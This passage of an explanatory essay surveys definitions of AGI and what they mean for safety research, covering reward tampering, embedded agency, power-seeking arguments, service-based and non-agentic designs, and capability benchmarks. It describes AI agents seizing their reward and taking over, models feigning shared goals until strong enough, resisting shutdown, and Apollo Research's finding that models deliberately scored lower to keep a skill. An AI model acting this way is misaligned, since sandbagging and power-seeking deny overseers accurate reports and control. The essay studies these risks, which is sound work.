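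These arguments apply to systems that pursue goals. The broad definition can describe how well such a system would achieve its goals, but it gives no reason to think that every highly capable system will have goals of its own.

### Agents that seize their own reward

The formal version has been useful for a different reason, because Legg and Hutter's framework treats reward as a signal that reaches the agent from the environment. In a real machine, that signal passes through physical equipment, which a capable agent might learn to control. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020) connects this problem to their idea of intelligence. A sufficiently advanced reinforcement learner could count as an AGI, but it could also take over the world, neutralize anyone who threatened its dominance, and give itself the maximum reward from then on. This could happen even if its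 designers chose the right tasks to reward.

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, explain why such an agent might come to want to intervene in its own reward, which researchers call wireheading. Suppose a supervisor types a score into a computer whenever a robot has tidied a room. The robot's rewards so far fit two hypotheses about its goal, that it should get rooms tidy or that it should get scores into the computer. The robot can test them by typing in a score itself, and when it does, the reward arrives. Cohen and colleagues argue that no observation can refute the hypothesis that sending the reward was what satisfied people all along. An agent that accepts this hypothesis has a reason to wirehead.

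The argument depends on six assumptions, which Cohen lists in a follow-up essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. The agent must be at least as good as people at forming hypotheses, and it must rationally weigh the benefits of exploring against the drawbacks. It must not be strongly biased towards the goal its designers intended, and it must be able to test the alternatives without giving up much. Its possible actions must be varied enough to allow tampering. Finally, it must be able to beat weaker agents, such as people, who try to stop it.

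Cohen concludes that a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind, planning over the long term in an unknown environment, would cause everyone to die, even if it hated no one. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, the agent would outcompete people for resources such as energy, leaving none for growing food.

The assumption about bias seems the easiest to doubt. A monk may realize that narcotics would feel more rewarding than meditation and still refuse them, because they would change what he cares about. A trained system might similarly care about tidy rooms and not about the score. Whether training produces systems like the monk or like Cohen's agent is an empirical question, not a mathematical one, but designers can use the mathematics to see which assumptions to try to break.

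The formal framework has also produced results that are hard to guess from the one-sentence definition. Everitt and colleagues describe a proof about agents like AIXI whose rewards lie between −1 and 0. The end of an agent's experience counts as a reward of 0, so the agent prefers its environment to end and may destroy itself once it is intelligent enough to work out how. They suggest developers could use this reward range as a tripwire to stop a superintelligent system that arrives before people are ready for it.

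Other researchers have used the framework to look for safer designs. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, describe an agent that learns to earn reward at least as well as a human mentor, while relying on the mentor less and less. Given a further assumption, which they examine empirically, the agent eventually learns that nothing it does to the outside world will affect its reward, so it has no incentive to seek power there.

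*Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, proposes having an agent judge its plans by its current reward function, the rule that assigns its rewards. If a robot rewarded for tidy rooms considered rewriting this rule to reward untidy ones, it would foresee untidy rooms and reject the plan, because its current rule doesn't reward them. This doesn't help if the current rule is wrong, but it gives designers a clear principle and a clear account of the problem it solves.

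### An agent outside its world

*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a person playing a video game. The player watches the screen and presses buttons, but nothing in the game can alter the player's brain. Likewise, AIXI is defined as if nothing in its environment could overwrite the rule it uses to choose actions. A real AI runs on a computer inside the world, where people can edit its program or switch it off. Researchers use the term "embedded agency" for the problem of describing agents that are part of the world they act on.

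This affects some safety arguments more than others. AIXI can consider seizing its reward, because the equipment that sends the reward is part of the environment, but it cannot represent somebody changing its program. The framework is therefore more useful for studying reward seizing than for studying whether an agent would resist modification, though both matter equally in Bostrom's account.

AIXI also has no hypothesis that exactly describes a world containing a second AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that AIXI considers only environments whose probabilities a program could at least approximate from below, and no program can approximate AIXI itself this way. This gap is awkward for safety theory because Everitt and colleagues' argument about control concerns conflicts between agents in a shared environment.

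Unlimited computation is another unrealistic assumption. Everitt and colleagues note that ordinary probability theory assumes that an agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. Real agents constantly face uncertainty that this assumption rules out, such as how to bet on the 50th digit of π before calculating it.

The most direct repair is to have the agent predict its own actions too, treating them as products of the same world. Wyeth and Hutter call this version joint AIXI and test it in a very simple environment, where the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives that number as its reward. They prove that an adversary could pick a sequence of actions for which the agent's predictions never settle on this rule, which most people would quickly spot. They don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence itself, so the proof doesn't show that it would fail in practice. Rescaling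 the agent's probabilities so that they always add up to 1 does let it learn every environment that doesn't involve chance.

MIRI researchers developed a more sophisticated fix using a "reflective oracle", a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can consult it. With it, a version of AIXI can include agents like itself among its hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter consider this an excellent approach, partly because a computer with unlimited time could approximate one such oracle increasingly well. But the agent still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how the theory applies to an AI that improves itself by rewriting its own code.

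Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went further and treated the agent as just a collection of bits in the world's computation. This seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but their approach rests on so few assumptions that Wyeth and Hutter doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence.

These problems concern the equation and AIXI. The one-sentence definition doesn't require an agent to be separate from its world, and a robot that people can unplug may still be good or bad at achieving goals.

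### Starting without a clear boundary

MIRI defended working without an exact threshold for AGI by pointing out that research often begins before exact definitions exist. People used numbers for thousands of years before mathematicians defined them properly, and mathematicians used the square root of −1 for about two centuries before they understood what it meant. It was also never obvious which vehicle was the first self-driving car. In 1995 a car crossed the United States, driving itself for 98.2% of the trip. By 2013, Google's car had covered more than 500,000 miles under computer control without an accident, but it still struggled with snow and difficult merges.

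Yudkowsky adds that defining something too early can be a mistake. If early scientists had defined fire as the release of phlogiston, a substance that doesn't exist, their definition would have assumed a false explanation of fire. It was better to point to the hot, orange stuff coming out of the sticks. This mistake is possible even with an exact definition. One researcher defined self-improvement as an increase in the Kolmogorov complexity of an isolated system, and by that definition improvement can only be very slow. Yudkowsky objects that an AI could invent powerful technologies without improving in that sense.

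Early work can also produce useful results. MIRI (2014) gives the example of covert channels, hidden routes by which information can leak out of a computer system. Security researchers successfully studied them decades before anyone saw them used in practice. MIRI claimed only that early work on AGI safety was worth trying, not that it would go as well.

These examples don't show that a definition can stay vague. Engineers working on self-driving cars could measure accident rates and how often a car got stuck, whatever they called the technology. But someone deciding whether a car may drive without a person at the wheel needs to know exactly what the car can do.

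In June 2026, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compared the vagueness of AGI's definition to driving to the Bay Area. The area has no clear boundary, but that matters only to drivers who are getting close. The comparison is a good defense of the early research, much of which was done when AGI seemed decades away. It is less reassuring now that OpenAI has said AGI may have arrived. AI researchers also don't agree on how far they have to go, unlike a driver with a map.

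Luke Muehlhauser wrote in MIRI's 2013 essay on AGI that he expected to pick a new working definition within the next 20 years, as AGI drew nearer. By 2018, Everitt and colleagues already needed a second definition. They used the broad definition for intelligence, but defined AGI as a system that equals or exceeds human intelligence in a wide variety of cognitive tasks.

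## Separating ability from goals and autonomy

Being able to do a task is different from trying to do it. The broad definition measures success, which usually requires both. Richard Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* (2020) argues for separating the two. Ngo, a former research engineer at DeepMind, was dissatisfied with existing arguments about AGI risk and rebuilt the case from four claims: people will build AIs much more intelligent than humans, those AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals, their goals will conflict with ours, and they will gain control of humanity's future. He thinks there is a significant chance of all this happening unless people make a concerted effort to prevent it.

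If "intelligence" includes pursuing goals, anyone who agrees that AIs will be highly intelligent has also accepted, without hearing an argument, part of the claim that they will be agents. Ngo therefore splits Legg's definition into understanding how to do a task and being motivated to apply that understanding, and uses "intelligence" only for the first.

This is a stronger objection to Legg and Hutter's equation than to their sentence. In the equation, an agent is only a rule for choosing actions. Suppose two people play the Two Coins Game with biased coins, and both always guess one head. One hasn't noticed the bias, while the other has worked it out exactly but doesn't care about the money. They follow the same rule, so they get the same score. The sentence uses the word "ability", so the second player could still be said to have an ability she isn't using.

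### Training for each task or generalizing

Ngo also distinguishes two ways of building a system that can do many tasks. In the task-based approach, developers optimize a system for each task separately. He compares this to electricity, a powerful and general technology that people must adapt to each use. His examples from 2020 include the programs that played Go and StarCraft, which did well only at tasks they had been trained on extensively.

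In the generalization-based approach, a system learns skills on some tasks and reuses them on others. The language model GPT-2 learned to predict the next word in text, then achieved record results on several other language tasks without special training for them. Similarly, evolution and childhood prepare people for adult jobs mostly through tasks that look nothing like those jobs.

Ngo expected the task-based approach to work well where data is plentiful, perhaps automating most of the work in medicine, law and mathematics. He doubted it would produce a good chief executive. Hiring people and setting a company's direction depend on the state of the company and the wider world, and there are far too few chief executives to supply the examples that reinforcement learning needs. He reserves "AGI" for systems that generalize well enough to reach human level on a wide range of tasks, including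 jobs like chief executive. In a 2022 interview with Daniel Filan, *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, he explained that a system can manage a narrow task with memorized rules of thumb, but needs something more when its tasks vary widely, last for weeks or come with little data.

The boundary depends partly on how people divide up tasks. For example, AlphaZero, a game-playing program, trained against itself and then faced human opponents, who play differently. Playing against itself and playing against humans could count as one task or two.

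The broad definition leaves out this distinction because it depends only on whether a system succeeds. But how a system acquired its abilities matters for safety research. Developers who train a system task by task have a fairly good idea of what it can do, whereas a system that generalizes may turn out to be good at things nobody trained it for, such as manipulating people or breaking into computers.

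### A dispute over a paraphrase

Ngo paraphrased Legg's definition as the ability to do well on a broad range of cognitive tasks. In the discussion below *AGI safety from first principles*, a commenter asked whether he had changed the wording on purpose. The commenter gave the example of a child who completes Raven's Progressive Matrices, a visual reasoning test, without any particular interest in doing so. The child does well on a cognitive task but is less clearly achieving a goal. The commenter thought people usually mean something like Ngo's version when they talk about human intelligence, and something like Legg and Hutter's when they talk about machines.

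Ngo replied that he had only wanted to make the definition easier for readers who didn't know reinforcement learning. In the formal version, the reward comes from the environment, so an environment is effectively a task. The agent's body is also part of the environment, and the agent sends instructions to the body. He added the word "cognitive" so that readers wouldn't think a physically stronger agent was more intelligent. After learning that the environment included the reward, the commenter was less sure that the two versions differed.

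This reply explains the paraphrase but doesn't remove the problem Ngo himself had raised. A bored child who puts down her pencil gets no marks on a test, even if she could have earned full marks by finishing it.

The commenter then asked whether being smarter could ever make an agent do worse. Ngo said it could in a particular environment, such as one where a powerful being punishes all smart agents. It could also happen when an agent discovers important considerations one at a time, and each changes what seems best.

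The commenter gave a numerical example of this. Suppose strategy A is worth 10, B is worth −10 and C is worth 20, and every environment has this structure. An agent that reasons a little chooses A. With one more step of reasoning it switches to B, and with another it switches to C. An investor might go through the same stages. A beginner buys a bit of everything and does fine, a more sophisticated one tries to beat the market and loses to professionals, and an even better one learns to beat the professionals.

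By the broad definition, the agent that chooses B is the least intelligent of the three, even if it runs the same program as the agent that chooses A but has more computing power. Ngo accepted this, arguing that either someone had picked a peculiar set of environments and should use a wider one, or the extra reasoning had led the agent into a "valley of bad thinking". In the second case, he was willing to say that more of a usually valuable trait had made the agent less intelligent.

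The commenter would have preferred a definition that left whether smarter agents do better as an empirical question. For example, in some negotiations, an agent that can prove it is not very clever may do better because it wins more trust. It seems odd to call that agent smarter on some deeper level. Ngo liked this example and agreed that a definition based on cognitive processes, such as planning and abstraction, would be better than one based on behavior. He thought behavior had been a good place to start when researchers were "much more allergic to talking about AGI". Even if both kinds of definition ranked every possible agent in the same order, he would expect researchers to learn more from the cognitive one.

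The dip between A and C could matter for forecasting. Developers who tracked only success would see their system get worse as they gave it more computing power, and might not expect the jump that followed. They would have some warning if they could also measure the reasoning itself.

But nobody yet has the definition Ngo wants. Two years later he told Filan that general intelligence was still a "pre-paradigmatic concept" and that researchers didn't understand in detail how it worked. He hoped it would turn out like energy, which people learned to harness on a huge scale during the industrial revolution before they had a precise concept of it. Researchers don't yet have an agreed way to measure his "understanding", as they do for success.

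### Capability, planning and awareness

Other researchers have replaced the single idea of intelligence with a list of properties. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, says explicitly that by "more intelligent" he means better at things like planning, learning and communicating, and not better at "achieving objectives". He then describes the systems that worry him by three properties:

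- Advanced capability means outperforming the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion.
- Agentic planning means using a model of the world to make plans that serve the system's objectives, and then carrying them out.
- Strategic awareness means that this model is good enough to show what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people.

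AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, plans agentically, but its model covers only the board, so it lacks strategic awareness. A strategically aware system could predict roughly as well as a person what would happen if it resisted being switched off, and would use that prediction in its plans. A language model that writes an excellent business plan because someone asked for one isn't planning agentically in Carlsmith's sense, unless it chose the words to promote an objective of its own.

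Each property supports a different step in the argument about risk. Without advanced capability, a system's attempts to gain power would be easy to stop. Without agentic planning, we could predict little about its behavior from the idea that power is useful for almost any goal, and without strategic awareness it wouldn't see how power could help. Carlsmith doesn't require AGI, because a system could be dangerous with only some of the abilities people have. He estimated a 65% chance that building systems with all three properties would be possible and affordable by 2070. He put the probability of the whole chain of events, ending in existential catastrophe, at about 5%, and later raised it to more than 10%.

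Separating the properties also lets him ask whether useful AI has to be agentic. Translating languages and classifying proteins don't seem to require agency. He warns against assuming that AI will need a capacity merely because people use it for the same task, since such predictions have a poor record. Still, he expects strong incentives to build agentic planners, mainly because so much valuable work, from running experiments to selling products, involves choosing actions for their results. He would be substantially comforted if such planners turned out not to be especially useful. The broad definition doesn't help much with this question because it describes every intelligent system as an agent pursuing a goal.

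### Autonomy and its neighbors

The physicist Anthony Aguirre treats autonomy as the important addition. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) defines AGI as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). Full AGI has all three at or above the level of top human experts. He thinks this combination makes people so effective and would let machines replace them wholesale.

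Aguirre uses the definition to decide which systems the law should restrict. Developers of systems that combine all three properties would face strict liability, so they would have to pay for harm even if they had not been careless. Developers of more limited systems would have some protection from this liability. He wants companies to build "Tool AI", which may be extremely capable but lacks at least one of the three properties. The broad definition couldn't support this rule, because a system that waits for approval at every step might achieve as many goals as one that doesn't.

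Autonomy is different from motivation. A thermostat runs for years without supervision, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as an agentic planner. Conversely, a system that schemed to escape might have very little autonomy if people checked everything it did. A company can quickly increase a system's autonomy by no longer requiring a person to approve each action, without changing what the system is disposed to do.

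*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) rates AI systems from 0 to 5 on autonomy, generality, efficacy and goal complexity. Efficacy is a system's power to affect its environment, with effects on the physical world rated higher than effects in a simulation. Goal complexity ranges from a single direct aim to aims with many interlocking parts. The paper's ratings of four systems, all now old, show how much one system's ratings can differ across the four properties.

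| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Waymo's car has higher ratings than ChatGPT-3.5 on every property except generality, and it can kill someone directly. ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have the same generality rating, but Claude could operate a computer, which gave it more autonomy and efficacy. A regulator who looked only at generality would have treated the two models alike. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel match each property to a type of oversight. For example, more autonomous systems need closer monitoring, and complex goals make it harder to check whether a system is doing what people want.

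Their four properties don't include motivation. Goal complexity measures how complicated a goal the system can handle, which is closer to capability than to motivation. It includes generating the system's own goals only at the top level. Two systems could have identical ratings while one served its users and the other worked against them, so the ratings don't provide the separation Ngo was looking for.

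### General ability without a general agent

If ability and goals are separable, it may be possible to build one without the other. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposes getting general intelligence from a collection of services, which he calls "comprehensive AI services", or CAIS. One AI system might translate, another might design circuits, and others would do the research and development for new services. Together they could eventually do any task people wanted done, though no single system could do everything. Drexler summarizes the proposal in a slide from his talk *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*: "The 'C' in CAIS does the work of 'G' in AGI".

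Drexler uses translation as his model of a safe service. A superb translator needs to know a great deal about the world, but its task has a clear end, and seizing power would only interfere with finishing it. He supports this with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which implies that even a very intelligent system could have small, bounded goals for which self-preservation and extra resources have no value. People could still build agents, and he expects some will want to, but agents would be one product among many rather than the source of general ability. He acknowledges that the services could help people with bad intentions or make dangerous agents easier to build.

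Carlsmith points out that a group of services can together form an agent. Suppose one system proposes plans for a company, another predicts their effect on earnings, a third checks whether human judges would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the chosen plan into tasks for other systems. None of them is trying to make the company money, but the whole group is planning to do so. This design has the advantage that people could do some of the tasks, such as the legal and ethical check. However, Carlsmith expects pressure to automate those tasks too, as people come to slow the system down.

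Ngo doubted that the task-based approach would scale as far as Drexler hoped. He told Filan that training a single system, so that its parts adjust to one another, should be much more efficient than getting many separate systems to cooperate. Language models have since provided some evidence for Ngo's view. In 2023 Drexler wrote that they had weakened his argument that one general system would be too complicated to build, and that general agents might be easier to develop than he had thought. He still saw no good reason to prefer a single powerful agent.

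*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different kind of system without goals, called "Scientist AI", as an alternative to the generalist agents that leading companies were concentrating on. Developers would train it to explain events rather than bring them about. One part would produce theories that explain the available data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions, giving the probability that each answer is true.

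One proposal is to use the Scientist AI as a guardrail. Before an AI agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of various harms and block the action if the risk was too high. It would need to understand deception and predict how dangerous agents behave, without being one itself.

Even a system that only makes predictions can affect the world. A forecast that a candidate will win an election may help the candidate win, so a system could make its forecasts more accurate by influencing events. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking for predictions about an imaginary world where the Scientist AI doesn't exist or has no influence. They would also keep its training objective independent of its interactions with the real world.

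The researchers who proposed the Scientist AI acknowledge that someone could easily turn it into an agent. A person or a short program could ask it what to do next to achieve some goal, do it, report what happened and ask again. Universal intelligence is therefore a poor guide to the danger. On its own, the Scientist AI would score badly in most environments because it wouldn't act to obtain rewards. Inside this loop, it might score extremely well with exactly the same knowledge of the world.

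### Ability that doesn't show

Legg and Hutter include goals because intelligence without them would be unobservable and have no practical effect, which is also an objection to separating ability from goals. This seems right for a system that would never act under any circumstances. But safety researchers worry about abilities that somebody could use later, and a user with a goal is enough to put the Scientist AI's abilities to use.

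Tests can miss an ability for ordinary reasons. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that the same underlying model can have a very different profile depending on its tools and surroundings. For example, a model that fails a research task without internet access might succeed with it.

A system might also hide its abilities. Bengio and colleagues argue that if an AI had goals that conflicted with ours and was still weaker than we are, it would be rational for it to pretend to share ours until it could get its way. The same reasoning could apply to its abilities. In 2024, Alexander Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception, found that some leading models deliberately did worse on an arithmetic test after reading that a high score would lead to the removal of that skill.

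Such results show that hidden ability can be observed. Researchers can compare a model's scores with and without a reason to fail, and a large gap means the model can do more than its lower score suggests. But the comparison would miss a model that held back in both conditions, because there would be no gap.

The one-sentence definition allows for hidden ability. A model that fails a test so that it can keep a skill may be achieving its goal, and it would show the skill in other environments. But in the equation and in nearly every practical test, examiners choose the goal, so the score depends on both what the system can do and what it is disposed to do. Examiners can't tell from a low score whether the system lacked the ability or the disposition.

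On the other hand, Legg and Hutter have reason to insist on evidence, because anyone can claim that a weak system has hidden abilities. The claim is worth taking seriously only if whoever makes it can describe the conditions in which the ability would appear, such as better tools, a different reward or more training.

### The price of extra properties

Ngo's split adds only one concept, motivation, but it is a difficult one. He says that existing theories of goal-directed agents don't help predict what goals an AGI will have. Once a definition separates understanding from performance, researchers can no longer judge a system's intelligence by its results alone.

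Carlsmith needs three thresholds, while the broad definition needs at most one. Advanced capability is the easiest to check, although its meaning changes as different tasks become sources of power. Agentic planning is much harder to check. Carlsmith doesn't assume that anyone could easily tell whether a system does it, and he couldn't say whether AlphaStar, which plays StarCraft, did. Strategic awareness comes in degrees, so someone has to decide how much is enough. He considers confusion about concepts like these one of the most likely ways for his argument to mislead.

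Aguirre's added criterion, autonomy, is easier to assess, because people can often see how much supervision a system gets. But developers control that supervision, so a company could keep a very capable system just below the threshold until it wanted to remove the limits.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use four scales with six levels each, which gives 1,296 possible profiles. Efficacy is the most complicated scale, because its levels come from a grid that combines four degrees of impact with three kinds of environment. They say the relative weights in the grid may need adjusting for particular uses. They also mention several ways to measure goal complexity, including the length of a task's plan, and these may give different results.

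The lists also differ from one another. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) describes agents by five properties, including learning and temporal coherence, the ability to stay consistent over time. It collects ways of measuring each property, and one benchmark supplies ten measures for tool use alone.

Some of this complexity is useful. An argument that AI will seek power has to distinguish capability from agentic planning, because the conclusion doesn't follow from capability alone. Someone deciding how closely to supervise a system needs to know about its autonomy and efficacy. But each requirement added to a definition also excludes some systems. For example, a rule that covered only autonomous agents would leave out a Scientist AI even if its owner was using it to design a weapon.

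## Measuring AGI against human abilities

Carlsmith and Aguirre both use human experts to describe how capable a dangerous system would be. Other researchers define AGI by comparing it with people. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach because humans are the only existing example of general intelligence, although some AI researchers deny that even humans are general. People can also take the same tests as machines, which gives researchers a threshold that Legg and Hutter's scale lacks.

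Comparing machines with people also matters for safety research because people have to supervise the machines. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) points out that supervision gets harder as a system's abilities pull further ahead of its overseer's. Someone watching AlphaGo play an unusual move may not know whether it is good or bad. Comparing a system's abilities with people's therefore gives some warning of when human supervision will stop being reliable.

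Shane Legg co-wrote three Google DeepMind papers that measure AI against human abilities. The second, by Shah and colleagues, uses the standard set out in the first, by Morris and colleagues.

### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues rate systems on performance and generality. Performance has six levels, most of which correspond to percentiles of adults who have the relevant skill. Generality has two categories. A narrow system does one clearly defined task or set of tasks, while a general one does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Their examples date from September 2023.

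| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Not applicable | Calculator | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from around 1970 | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, a grammar checker | None |
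| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

A general system's level is the minimum it reaches on most tasks, so it may do much better on some. The chatbots of 2023 wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level but were only Emerging at mathematics and factual accuracy. Morris and colleagues therefore classed them as Emerging AGI.

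Competent AGI is a higher standard than it sounds, because the machine is compared with different skilled adults for each task. A machine that matched the median programmer, lawyer and translator, each in their own field, would have a wider range of skills than any individual person.

Morris and colleagues rate systems by what they can do, whether or not anybody uses them. If AGI meant a machine that had replaced workers, a machine that could do every job wouldn't count until employers and lawmakers let it replace them. Morris and colleagues also prefer a series of levels, like those for self-driving cars, to a single threshold, partly so that policymakers don't overlook the risks that arise along the way. But they divide generality only into narrow and general, whereas Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade it in levels too.

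Morris and colleagues rate autonomy on a separate scale. At the lowest level, people do everything themselves. At higher levels, AI serves as a tool, like a search engine, then as a consultant that summarizes documents on request, a collaborator, an expert that leads the work with human guidance, and finally a fully autonomous agent. Greater capability makes the higher levels possible, but people can still choose a lower one. For example, a hospital could use an Expert AGI only as a consultant. So unlike Aguirre, Morris and colleagues would call a system AGI even if it never acted without permission. They associate misalignment and the concentration of power mainly with full autonomy.

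Shah and colleagues use Level 4, Exceptional AGI, to define which systems DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm addresses. The plan covers chatbots, agents and some ways AI might improve itself. It defers the new risks of superintelligence and the possibility that a system's goals drift over time.

However, they chose the level only as an illustration. Different capabilities enable different severe harms, so they say nobody can point to one level at which the risks begin. To decide whether a model needs safeguards against misuse, they test it for specific dangerous capabilities. The level therefore helps them define a research program but doesn't trigger any precautions.

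### A score out of 100

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. The standard is a single adult rather than the combined skills of all such adults, so researchers don't have to compare a machine with a different specialist for every task.

*A Definition of AGI* bases its choice of tests on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which psychologists developed from more than a century of statistical analysis of test results. The theory divides intelligence into broad abilities, such as working memory, and divides those into narrower ones, such as repeating a short list of digits. Most major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals now follow the theory, at least implicitly.

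Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the theory into ten domains. They weighted each domain at 10% of the total score to reward breadth, and a system needs 100% to count as AGI.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
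| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-4 scored zero in four domains. GPT-5 improved in three of them but still scored zero in the fourth, long-term memory storage. The questions there are easy for most people. They include naming a woman the system met yesterday and formatting a balance sheet according to a standard discussed earlier in the week. GPT-5 also earned none of the four points for avoiding hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as facts. The definition's official website gives scores only for these two models, both of which are now old.

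Users can work around some of these weaknesses. A programmer can paste an entire codebase into a model's context, the text it can process at once, so the model doesn't need to remember the code from an earlier session. A model can also search the internet for a fact it can't recall reliably. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they create a brittle illusion of generality. They expected long contexts to fail on tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated information.

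That warning is useful for forecasting when machines will match people. But a workaround may be as dangerous as the ability it replaces. A model that keeps its notes in a file could run a long hacking campaign without remembering anything from one day to the next.

### How an average hides a missing ability

Suppose system A scores 9 out of 10 in each of ten domains, while system B gets full marks in nine domains and zero for storing memories. Both average 90%, although B can't retain anything new it learns. Hendrycks and colleagues give almost the same example and describe such a system as impaired by "amnesia". They recommend publishing all ten domain scores alongside the total.

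Another solution is a formula that penalizes weak domains. The harshest such formula uses only the lowest score. A gentler one is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. The table adds an invented system C, which is identical to B except that it scores 1 out of 10 for storing memories.

| System | Average | Geometric mean | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% | 90% |
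| B | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| C | 91% | 79% | 10% |
| GPT-5 | 57% | 0% | 0% |

Both formulas expose B's missing ability, but they also give GPT-4 and GPT-5 the same score, zero, despite the large improvement between them. The geometric mean also changes abruptly when the score for one ability is near zero. If GPT-5 had earned a single point for storing memories, its geometric mean would have jumped from 0% to about 49%.

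*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) groups abilities into families, such as reasoning, memory and tool use, and scores a system in each family by its worst result on any set of tests. It doesn't combine these scores into a total. Each level requires a minimum score in every family, so a high score in one can't make up for failing another.

Hendrycks and colleagues average a system's scores across abilities, but they also compare a mind to an engine, which its weakest part holds back. That comparison better supports using the lowest score. The lowest score is a good test of whether a machine can match people in every area, but it could be badly misleading about danger, because a system that was superb at hacking but had no long-term memory would score zero.

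### DeepMind's ten faculties

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) address what to test, a question Morris and colleagues left open. They start from ten faculties, eight of them basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

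In their procedure, researchers first give a system a range of tasks for each faculty, preferably private ones so that it can't have seen the answers in training. They then give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults with at least a high-school education. Finally, they calculate what percentage of these people the system outperforms on each faculty.

The result is a profile with no overall score. A system below the human median on even one faculty has a significant weakness. A system above the median on all ten would probably do well in many real situations. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten could match almost anyone in the sample, though Burnell and colleagues would want further checks before drawing conclusions.

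Burnell and colleagues published profiles of three hypothetical systems but none of a real one. Good tests were missing for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and many existing tests in other areas were public, so models might have trained on the answers. They were working with academic researchers to fill these gaps. They also acknowledge that researchers still need to find out how a weakness in one faculty affects a system's real-world work. Until then, a profile can show where a system falls behind people but not how much that affects its work.

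### Human time as a yardstick

Tasks can also be measured by how long they take people. In 2023, Richard Ngo proposed calling a system a "t-AGI" if it beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t. A one-minute AGI might beat experts at answering questions about a short text, while a one-month AGI would have to beat them at substantial projects. The standard rises with t because experts with more time can plan, experiment and correct their mistakes.

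METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures something similar for a narrower set of tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It usually takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the human time for a task. An AI agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success to the human time:

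P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and k determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. For example, a model with an h of 4 hours and a k of 1 would succeed on 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks.

The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the model works. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Solving a thousand one-hour problems would not count as a thousand-hour task, because several people could easily divide the work.

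The horizon has grown rapidly, from about two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. Cotra (2026) writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.5 could manage tasks of about five hours, and that Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, reached about twelve. Cotra, who works at METR, had guessed in January that the longest horizon would be 24 hours by the end of 2026.

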